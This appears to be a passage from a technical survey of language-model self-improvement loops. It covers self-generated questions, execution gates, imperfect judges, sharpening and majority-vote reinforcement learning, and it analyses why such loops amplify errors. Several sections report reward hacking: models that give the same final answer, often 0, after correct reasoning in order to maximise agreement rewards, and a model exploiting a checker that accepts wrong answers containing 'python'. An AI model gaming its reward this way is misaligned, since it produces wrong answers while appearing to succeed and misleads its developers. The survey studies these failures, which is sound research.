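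R-Quest has a frozen copy of the starting model compare each new question with eight others from the same batch, and withholds the reward if any of them is the same type of problem. If a type makes up a fraction $p$ of the batch, a question of that type has about a $(1-p)^8$ chance of passing, which is 43% when $p$ is 0.1 and 6% when $p$ is 0.3. By the fifth round, the five most common types made up 24% of R-Quest's training questions, compared with 69% of R-Zero's. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight made the questions more varied but lowered the solver's test scores, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of familiar problems.

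Models can write unanswerable questions even when they work from documents. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen3 models write questions and requests about short excerpts from the *Cartridges* research paper, the LongHealth patient records and the QASPER set of scientific papers. Five kinds of prompt asked for factual questions, summaries, restructured information, practical uses or creative discussion. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked whether each question had support in its excerpt.

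| Source | Model that wrote the questions | Grounded in the excerpt | No support | Template left unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridges | Qwen3-4B | 70.9% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Cartridges | Qwen3-32B | 86.8% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3-4B | 74.7% | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3-32B | 88.2% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| QASPER | Qwen3-4B | 94.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| QASPER | Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

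Some questions fell into none of the three categories. The larger model always filled in its templates, but on the *Cartridges* paper it wrote unsupported questions almost as often as the smaller one did.

"Grounded" is a weaker standard than "answerable", because a creative question counted as grounded if it drew on an idea in the excerpt, even if the excerpt didn't answer it. In half of the rows, Qwen3-32B also checked its own questions. The researchers used GPT-5.5 and manual inspection to test and refine the model's instructions for checking, but they don't give an error rate for the checks.

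For each grounded question, Qwen3-32B also marked the sentences or phrases that supported it, so the researchers could measure how much of the text the questions covered. Coverage grew quickly at first and then levelled off. The questions eventually covered about 93% to 94% of the *Cartridges* paper, 76% to 86% of the patient records and 78% to 82% of the scientific papers. The last two sources had 65,000 questions and requests each, yet roughly a fifth of their text had none. Some of that text may not have been worth asking about, but much of the covered text had five or more questions from the same kind of prompt.

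Using different prompts helped less than one might expect, because they often led to the same passages. The researchers compared the text $A$ that one kind of prompt covered with the text $B$ that another covered, using the Jaccard overlap:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two prompts each cover 60 pages of a document and share 40 of them, their overlap is 0.5, because they share 40 of the 80 pages they cover between them. The average overlap was between 0.55 and 0.68 on the *Cartridges* paper and about 0.39 to 0.46 on the other two sources. Some overlap is inevitable when each prompt covers much of a document, so not all of it reflects a preference for certain passages.

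Layout also influences which passages a model asks about. Alimaskina and colleagues placed a banner above each of a set of inconspicuous paragraphs, calling it the most important passage in the excerpt. The share of questions about these paragraphs rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, although the paragraphs themselves had not changed. Leftover web-page code drew an even larger share. When the researchers scattered copies of one such fragment through the documents, an average of 53% to 85% of the questions across six models were about the fragment, depending on the source. A check for support in the source would let these questions through because the fragment was in the text.

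More varied prompts can also produce more bad questions. For a table of 600 facts with no surrounding prose, factual prompts covered 504 cells, and 99.5% of the resulting questions were grounded. Requests to restructure the table were unsupported 63% of the time, and creative prompts 90% of the time. The creative prompts never produced a question about a specific cell.

Fixing the subject of each question in advance worked better than asking for variety. When the researchers assigned each question to a specific sentence, questions about the leftover code fell to 53% on the *Cartridges* paper and about 17% on the other two sources. When they asked for four different questions at a time, the rates were 75%, 32% and 43%. But a question about one sentence may miss connections between distant parts of a document. The study examined only the generated material, so it doesn't show how much the gaps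 would harm a model trained on that material.

### A gate that runs the program

*Survive or Collapse* compares how much the gate and the reward matter. In its main task, the proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output. Qwen3-4B-Base plays both roles. When the gate is on, a computer runs each program twice and admits it to the training set only if it finishes and gives the same output both times. When the gate is off, any response in the right format is admitted.

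The researchers also varied the rewards. The solver's reward was either grounded or based on agreement. For the grounded reward, a computer compared the solver's answer with the program's real output. The agreement reward was proportional to how many of the solver's 16 attempts gave the same answer. The proposer earned more when the solver missed either the program's real output or the output that the proposer had claimed.

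They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two integer variables, where every valid program has exactly one output. The table gives the accuracy of the solver in each configuration. (The researchers did not run the eighth possible combination, a grounded solver with an ungrounded proposer and the gate on.)

| Gate | Solver's reward | Output used for the proposer's reward | Python accuracy | Artificial-language accuracy |
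|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Real | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Real | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Real | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Grounded | Claimed | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Real | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

In Python, the gate made far more difference than the reward. With the gate, even the solver that learned only from agreement with itself reached 0.67, close to the 0.71 of the solver that learned from real outputs. Without the gate, every configuration fell below 0.01. Accuracy on two related tasks, predicting inputs and writing code, followed the same pattern.

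The solvers trained on agreement collapsed because they learned to agree on wrong answers. To measure this, the researchers subtracted the solver's accuracy from its average agreement reward. If all 16 attempts answer 0 when the correct output is 7, the agreement reward is 1, the accuracy is 0 and the gap is 1. Without the gate, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 training steps, which means the attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. Equal rewards give every attempt an advantage of zero, so further training could do little to correct them.

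The grounded solvers failed in Python for a different reason. Some programs print a different result each time they run, for example because the order of items in a set can change. Without the gate, the training set filled up with such programs, and even a correct prediction might not match the recorded output. This explains why the solver stopped learning from its rewards, but is a weaker explanation for why accuracy fell to almost zero instead of staying at 0.14.

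In the artificial language, where output can't vary, the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate, while those trained on agreement still fell below theirs. The second kind of collapse can therefore happen without unreliable programs. The gate's benefits are less certain here, because the runs with it improved by only seven to ten points, and each test used 150 problems, which gives a standard error of about four points.

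The researchers also made the gate leak by admitting a fixed fraction of the programs that failed its test. In these runs, the solver learned from agreement and the proposer from its own claimed outputs. With a 5% leak, the gap between agreement and correctness in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed, at 0.668 compared with 0.674. Accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak. An average over several kinds of test did not reveal this collapse on the task the model was training for. With the 40% leak, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below its starting value only when the leak reached 70%.

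These percentages are shares of the rejected programs, not of the training set, where bad programs may have been more or less common. The effect also seems to depend on timing. When the researchers trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak, accuracy was 0.48 at step 500, compared with 0.69 without the leak. This gap is odd, because a leak present from the start did almost no harm, and it may just reflect large variation between runs.

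When the solver learned from agreement without the gate, a grounded proposer made the collapse in Python happen sooner, which the researchers call the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that a proposer rewarded on real outputs writes cleaner, more regular programs, which make it easier for the solver to settle on one wrong answer. They don't test this explanation separately, and in the artificial language the solver ended up more accurate with a grounded proposer (0.38) than without one (0.18).

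A strict filter can also leave too little data to train on. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training set, and progress stalled. Loosening the filter didn't help, and the researchers attribute the shortage to the narrow range of difficulty the system accepts.

These experiments don't show that a model can safely learn from agreement as long as it filters its own questions, because the gate in *Survive or Collapse* runs every program, which establishes for certain whether the program finishes and whether its two outputs match. A model deciding whether the question about the train has an answer can rely only on its own judgement. R-Zero's solver accepted between 74% and 90% of the invalid questions in Li and colleagues' test, and R-Quest's specially trained solver accepted about 14%. In the Python experiments, accuracy held up with a 20% leak but not with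 a 40% leak. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a solver without such training seems far too permissive to replace that gate. A direct test would keep the Python task and the agreement reward, but replace the two runs of each program with the model's own prediction of whether the outputs would match.

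## How repeated selection can make an error more common

A training loop runs its gate and its judge again in every round, so even a slight preference for wrong answers can build up. Take one kind of question, and let $q$ be the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The judge accepts wrong answers at the rate $a_w$ and right answers at the rate $a_r$, and the developers train the model to reproduce whatever the judge accepted. For every answer the model gives, the training set gains $q\,a_w$ wrong answers and $(1-q)\,a_r$ right ones. If the model learns to answer in exactly those proportions, the share of wrong answers in the next round is

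$$q' = \frac{q\,a_w}{q\,a_w + (1-q)\,a_r}$$

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of wrong answers for each right one:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{a_w}{a_r} \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Each round of selection multiplies the odds of an error by $a_w/a_r$, where $a_w$ is the fraction of wrong answers the judge accepts and $a_r$ is the fraction of right answers it accepts. Errors become less common only if the judge accepts wrong answers at a lower rate than right ones. A judge that accepts 40% of wrong answers therefore still reduces errors if it accepts more than 40% of right ones. If it accepts 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, errors become more common.

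### Five rounds with two kinds of question

Suppose 90% of the questions are ordinary and 10% fall in a blind spot. On the ordinary questions, the model initially gets 30% wrong, and the judge accepts 40% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. On the blind-spot questions, the model initially gets 20% wrong, and the judge accepts 95% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones.

| Round | Wrong on ordinary questions | Wrong in the blind spot | Overall accuracy |
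|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0% | 20.0% | 71.0% |
| 1 | 16.0% | 22.9% | 83.3% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 26.1% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 29.5% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 33.2% | 95.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 37.1% | 95.6% |

A developer who watched only overall accuracy would see a gain of almost 25 points and miss that errors in the blind spot had nearly doubled. Blind-spot questions account for 7% of all errors at the start and 85% after five rounds. Overall accuracy then falls slowly toward 90%, and is still 91% after twenty rounds.

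The judge would also appear to get worse. Over all questions, it accepts 44% of wrong answers before training and 87% after five rounds, because the errors that remain are mostly the kind it accepts. Its acceptance rate for each kind of question never changes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 papers on faulty graders, describes a study in which something similar may have happened. A verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

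The example's rates for ordinary questions are realistic. In another study in the survey, a language model grading answers to MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and 83.8% of the right ones, which gives a factor of 0.40 per round, close to the example's 0.44. Blind spots are most likely on hard questions. The verifier without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of its problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. Since it accepted only 51% of correct answers to the hardest quarter, errors there would become more common if it accepted a larger share of the wrong answers.

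The formula also shows how quickly two judges with the same average acceptance rates can produce different error rates. Suppose that 30% of answers are wrong, and that each judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. After one round, 4.5% of the accepted answers are wrong with either judge. If the first judge accepts a tenth of every kind of mistake, almost no wrong answers remain after five rounds. If the second always accepts one of ten equally common kinds of mistake and always rejects the other nine, the share of wrong answers rises from 4.5% after the first round to 6.8% after the fifth.

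Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme example from a controlled arithmetic experiment, in which the checker also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". Training with this checker produced a model with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

### What changes without the assumptions

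The example assumes that the judge stays the same, but in many loops it shares its weights with the solver and changes with it. If the judge again accepts whatever matches its own fresh answer, and there is only one wrong answer, then $a_w = q$ and $a_r = 1-q$. Each round then squares the odds of the error, so whichever answer is more common at the start takes over. An error that starts at 60% rises to 69%, 84% and 96% in three rounds, while one that starts at 40% falls to 31%, 16% and 4%.

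The example also assumes a fixed mix of questions. A proposer that learns from the solver's results can change the mix, as R-Zero's did when it wrote more and more invalid questions. If blind-spot questions rose from 10% to 30% of the total by the fifth round, overall accuracy would be 88%.

Finally, the model won't learn the exact proportions of the accepted answers. Small training steps only slow the process, but chance can change its outcome. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time, all four of four attempts will be wrong 81% of the time, leaving even a perfect judge with no correct answer to accept. Learning from one question can also change the model's answers to others, making them more or less accurate.

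### The same condition in reinforcement learning

Group-relative training doesn't copy the accepted answers, but whether errors grow still depends on which answers the grader accepts more often. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this for a single question and a grader whose mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right. With $J = a_r - a_w$, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

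$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(q)}\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(q)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Errors shrink if $J$ is positive and grow if it is negative. In the example above, $J$ is 0.50 for ordinary questions and −0.15 in the blind spot. Change is slow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and a model that never gives the right answer can't learn it in this way.

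Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as $J$ is positive, a noisy grader affects how fast the model learns but not the end result. To test this, they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python programs and flipped some of the rewards. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also finds that models tolerate random errors well. When the rates of false acceptance and false rejection both rose from 5% to 30%, the best score on unit tests fell only from 0.892 to 0.869, with one run per setting.

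When training length is limited, however, slower learning can still lead to a worse result. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues' model scored 20.8 with a clean grader. With $J$ at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the grader's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Random flips also represent a blind spot poorly, because they don't favour any particular mistake. Another study in the survey used a model's own wrong answers as its answer key. Accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction designed for random errors failed, even though the researchers gave it the true error rate.

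### The generation-verification gap

The researchers behind *Self-Questioning Language Models* chose their grading rules by asking whether checking an answer is easier than producing it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, a different team from the one behind *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, turned this idea into a quantity that researchers can measure. If $A(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$, and $A(f_g)$ its accuracy after a verifier $g$ has filtered or reweighted its answers, the generation-verification gap is

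$$\text{gap}(f,g) = A(f_g) - A(f)$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. With a judge that accepts or rejects each answer, the gap is the fall in the share of errors over one round:

$$q - q' = \frac{q(1-q)(a_r - a_w)}{q\,a_w + (1-q)\,a_r}$$

In the first round of the worked example, the gap is 14 points for ordinary questions and −2.9 points for questions in the blind spot. The average gap over all questions is 12.3 points, so a large positive average doesn't rule out a negative gap on some questions.

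Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers to each question. They also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. On school and competition mathematics, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining, provided the model reasoned before scoring each answer. The absolute gap showed no such trend. According to the paper, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly any method of checking, but one of its tables lists small positive gaps for one of them. When one model checked another's answers, a stronger verifier widened the gap, and a stronger generator narrowed it because the generator's mistakes were harder to spot.

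How much accuracy a model gains by filtering its own answers also depends on the task. On 3,610 factual questions, Qwen2 models with up to 72 billion parameters gained less than one percentage point, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so checking adds little. The average gain could also be near zero because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, the three smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing. The largest solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers raised this by 17 points. Filtering therefore helps on an easily checked task only if the model can do the checking.

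When Song and colleagues repeated the process with Qwen1.5 models on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of every size. Many answers can still be wrong when the gap is near zero. In the worked example, the gap falls from 12.3 points in the first round to 0.4 in the fifth, when more than a third of the answers in the blind spot are wrong. Judging produced only part of the improvement in Song and colleagues' models. The two smaller models gained more in the first round than their gap predicted, because training also taught them the required answer format.

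These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the gaps say little about current models. The definition applies to any model.

### Sharpening

A loop without outside feedback can't give a model information it doesn't already have. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how such a loop can still make the model more accurate. A model may be able to recognize a good answer that it rarely produces, and training can make that answer its usual one. They use the term "sharpening" for this shift in probability towards the answers that the model itself rates most highly.

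One version samples several answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest self-assigned reward and fine-tunes the model on it. The other uses reinforcement learning, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. The best possible result of this second version is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

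where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to question $x$. For their proofs, Huang and colleagues use the log-probability of the whole text as the reward, which raises each original probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and then rescales. With $\beta = 1$, a model that answered "Mercury" 90% of the time and "Venus" 10% would answer "Mercury" 98.8% of the time.

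Sharpening whole texts can change which answer a model gives most often. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through ten different texts, each with a probability of 6%, and the wrong answer through a single text with a probability of 40%. It is right 60% of the time, so a majority vote would choose the right answer. After sharpening with $\beta = 1$, the model is wrong 82% of the time, because sharpening favors the most probable text, which is the wrong one.

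Sharpening's benefit therefore depends on whether the answers a model rates highly are correct. Huang and colleagues found that they often are. For many combinations of model and task, sampling 50 answers and keeping the most probable one gave higher accuracy than choosing the most probable next piece of text at each step. Their guarantee for the fine-tuning version requires the original model to assign enough probability to high-quality answers for sampling to find them. In the proofs, however, "high-quality" means highly rated by the model.

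He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all rewards based on a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers sharpen the model in this way. For a majority vote with the same kind of penalty, a fully optimised update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether that answer is right or wrong. Actual training steps increase the odds by less. If the same answer keeps winning the vote, repeated updates move the model towards giving it every time.

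Researchers trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model kept its original answer, right or wrong, and became more confident in it. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Training on a wrong answer can still help a model solve other problems. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where its highest-rated answer was mostly wrong, and it began to solve two problems outside the training set. But these were the same two that had changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the model already tended to rate their correct answers highly. The result shows that learning can carry over between questions, but not that it would correct a blind spot.

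Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, they prove that the initial model's influence on a self-rewarding loop decays exponentially with the number of rounds, and they attribute the success of such loops to increasing internal stability and consistency. However, a loop can lose the influence of its initial model and still settle on wrong answers. In the selection formula, a blind-spot error takes over even if it is rare at first, although ordinary errors vanish even if they start out common. With the rates used above, a blind-spot error that started at 2% would pass 50% in the 23rd round.

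### Filters with knowledge of their own

A filter can add information if it contains information the model lacks. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that, for a statistical model retrained only on its own unfiltered output, more synthetic data can bring the error close to that of the first version but never below it.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how an imperfect outside filter affects repeated retraining. A model estimates the coefficients of a straight-line relationship, generates new data from its estimate, and retrains on the data that a verifier accepts. The verifier accepts points that lie close enough to the predictions from its own assumed range of coefficients. Over many rounds, the model's estimate converges to the centre of that range. The verifier's strictness affects the speed of convergence but not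 the final estimate.

Suppose the true slope is 2 and the verifier's selection favours values around 2.3. The error of a model that starts with an estimate of 3 will fall from 1 to 0.3, while the error of one that starts at 2.1 will rise from 0.1 to 0.3. The same verifier can therefore help a weak model and harm a good one, and early gains can turn into losses as a model improves.

Yi and colleagues also tested filtering on an image generator that had learned from 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits degraded badly. In Yi and colleagues' theory, a verifier with fixed beliefs, either a person or a better model, does the filtering. When a model filters its own data, its beliefs can shift as it is retrained, and there is no reason to expect them to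 move towards the truth.

### Three meanings of amplification

Researchers often say that a loop amplifies errors, but they can mean that an error becomes more frequent, that the model becomes more confident in it, or that the model's answers become less varied. Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers similarly lists self-confirming loops and diversity collapse as separate failures.

A test that uses only the model's most common answer can miss an increasingly frequent error, like the blind spot above, for a long time. If each blind-spot question has only one wrong answer, and the model gives it 20% of the time at the start, the most common answer stays right for eight rounds. In the ninth, the wrong answer's share passes 50%, and the most common answer becomes wrong on all of these questions at once.

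A model can become more confident without changing its usual answer. If a wrong answer rises from 60% of attempts to 96%, a test that scores only the most common answer will show one error both before and after. But the attempts now rarely disagree, so a developer can no longer use disagreement to find the mistake. By some measures, this is even an improvement. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) defines a solver's capability as giving answers with low uncertainty, so a model that became surer of "Mercury" would count as more capable.

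Variety can shrink while accuracy improves. For example, if training changes a model's success rate from 10% to 1% on one problem and from 60% to 99% on another, its average accuracy rises from 35% to 50%. But the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds, averaged over the two problems, falls from nearly 100% to 70%. Song and colleagues saw this pattern in their repeated rounds. The chance of at least one success rose when the model had a few attempts and fell when it had many, perhaps because the model failed to recognize correct answers that it rarely gave.

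Even a perfect grader can reduce variety. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the correct line of reasoning that is most common at the start gradually displaces the other correct ones. This does no harm on that question, but the displaced lines of reasoning might have been useful on others. A loop that discards rare correct answers does more lasting damage, because a better grader brought in later could only choose among the answers the model still gives.

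## Training loops that treat the majority answer as correct

Sampling many answers and submitting the most common one is an old way to improve a model's results after training. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the most common answer to train the model. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on a test's questions without showing it the answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common result becomes the answer key. The model then trains on 32 of these attempts, each of which earns 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was trained on each test separately.

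| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (easier competition problems) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Part of the gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model on the easiest of the five levels in MATH-500, the average length of its answers fell from 2,339 to 624 tokens. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of the original answers were probably cut off. The smaller model gained about 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on the hardest level to a lack of prior knowledge.

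If the model had only learned to give its original majority answer every time, it could at best have matched the accuracy of the original vote. On AMC, the smaller model ended more than 20 points above that, so its majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions, presumably because what it learned from other questions carried over.

### Accurate rewards from wrong answer keys

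At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those a perfect grader would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". Suppose that two of ten attempts answer 12, the other eight all give different answers, and all ten are wrong. The vote picks 12, so the two attempts that match it wrongly get a reward of 1, but the other eight correctly get 0, and 80% of the rewards are accurate. The model's answers to the AIME questions were similarly scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of them.

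The 92% overstates the quality of the training signal. All the reward errors fall on the 63% of questions with a wrong key, where about one reward in eight was wrong. In the example, the two wrong rewards are the only positive ones, so training still makes 12 more likely. Lucky hits discourage scattered mistakes, but if one of the other attempts had been right, it would also have earned nothing. The improvement probably comes mostly from questions where the vote is right and from habits that help on all questions, such as finishing in time.

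### Why more votes don't correct a wrong majority

A vote can go wrong through bad luck in the sampling, or because the answer that the model gives most often is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for questions with two possible answers. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the chance that a sample of $m$ votes picks the less common answer. The chance of a wrong key is then

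$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V), \qquad V \le \exp\left(-2m\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that a single attempt is right. More votes reduce $V$ quickly but leave $B$ unchanged, so they make a wrong key more likely when the model's most common answer is wrong.

Wang and colleagues designed a training method that makes more cautious updates when the votes are scattered. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. It addresses only errors caused by chance in sampling, because without outside information it can't distinguish a confident wrong majority from a confident right one. If 15 of 16 attempts wrongly say that Mercury is the hottest planet, the method treats that answer as reliable.

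The ordinary all-or-nothing reward treats an answer key the same whether 9 of 16 answers match it or all 16 do. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding information about how many answers agree, and notes that the most frequent answer to a complex problem is often wrong.

### From early gains to collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* applied the same reward to larger collections of problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 32 attempts per question and tested it on competition problems outside the training set. When the training problems came from MATH or older AIME competitions, training on the majority answer did about as well at its peak as training on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, it kept pace at first, but accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600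 steps, at about 75% of what training on correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes through the data.

As accuracy on DAPO fell, the reward rose sharply. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the maximum agreement reward because the attempts always match.

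*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on science questions. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel, after reaching the right formula. Every attempt gave the same answer, so every attempt earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports answers of 0 after correct reasoning. The ungated runs in *Survive or Collapse* ended similarly, with near-perfect agreement and almost no correct answers.

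Better settings seem to delay this collapse without preventing it. He and colleagues varied the randomness of sampling, the number of attempts, the batch size and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Even their most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also compared voting with rewards for confidence, and voting was among the slowest methods to degrade. Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers too short, and two rewards for low uncertainty about each next word led to repetition.

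*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested whether wrong keys cause the collapse by comparing training on correct answers, on all majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones left out. Training on all majority answers improved the model briefly and then harmed it, while leaving out the wrong ones kept it stable. The share of correct keys also fell steadily before accuracy dropped. This is good evidence that wrong keys cause the collapse, but leaving them out requires knowing the correct answers.

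### Why large training sets are more dangerous

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* also tried training on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and accuracy did not collapse. The researchers think the model soon settles on one answer to each of so few problems. Every attempt at a problem then earns the same reward, and training stops changing the model. With a large collection, the model keeps getting questions on which its attempts still disagree, and giving the same answer to every question is then an easier way to raise the reward than solving each one.

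The proof by He and colleagues that voting strengthens the initial majority answer can't explain this kind of collapse, because it considers one question at a time and assumes that the majority answer never changes. When a model answers 0 to everything, its majority answer has changed on nearly every question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to coupling between questions, meaning that an update from one question also shifts the answers to others. Each shift may be tiny, but the shifts add up if many questions push in a shared direction. In the paper's model, the number of questions at which collapse begins is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling, so doubling the coupling would cut that number to about a quarter. In label-free training, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring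 it caused the collapse to return.

Coupling may also explain how test-time reinforcement learning exceeds the accuracy of the original vote, since both effects depend on training on one question changing the answers to another. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models that are confident at the start never collapse, even in much longer training, but these models can still be confident in wrong answers.

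*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* offers three partial remedies. Developers can stop training early if they have a small set of questions with correct answers, and 1% of DAPO was enough to find when accuracy peaked. Taking all the keys from the original model's votes and never updating them kept training stable, with similar accuracy. The original model's wrong keys remain, but their number can't grow. Training only on the third of the questions with the highest agreement considerably delayed the collapse, and the model reached about the same accuracy as one trained on correct answers to all of DAPO.

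### R-Zero and questions with weak majorities

In the experiments so far, the questions came from existing collections. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, who are a different team from the one that studied sharpening, had the model write the questions too. R-Zero starts with two copies of a base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. While the solver's weights stay fixed, the proposer writes a question, the solver answers it ten times, and the proposer earns

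$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match the majority. A question on which five answers match earns 1, and one on which nine match earns 0.2. The system then subtracts a penalty if the question resembles others in the batch. Next, the proposer writes 8,000 questions and the gate keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match, a slightly narrower range than some descriptions of R-Zero give. The solver trains on these questions with the majority answers as the key, and the next round begins.

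The table shows average scores on mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model, with 15 solver training steps per round.

| Parameters | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and every model ended below its peak. The largest model kept improving the longest. Training the proposer helped, since the four-billion-parameter model reached only 45.0 when an untrained proposer wrote the questions.

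The majority answers became less accurate over the same rounds. VentureBeat reported that their accuracy, measured against a strong model such as GPT-4, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. If these figures apply to the four-billion-parameter model, which most of the paper's analyses used, its scores were still rising when more than a third of the answers treated as correct were wrong.

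Harder questions and invalid ones probably each explain part of the decline. Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's proposer wrote more and more invalid questions, which have no right answer and so can't have a correct key. The proposer's reward adds to the problem because it is highest when only half the solver's answers match, which is when the vote is least certain. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* delayed the collapse by choosing questions with high agreement instead, but a solver learns less from questions it already answers consistently.

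Huang and colleagues regard their gate as a check on quality as well as difficulty, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. Removing the gate lowered the average score from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning. However, Li and colleagues found that the gate kept invalid questions more often than valid ones, so it may have helped mainly by adjusting the questions' difficulty.

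### Measuring how the rewards go wrong

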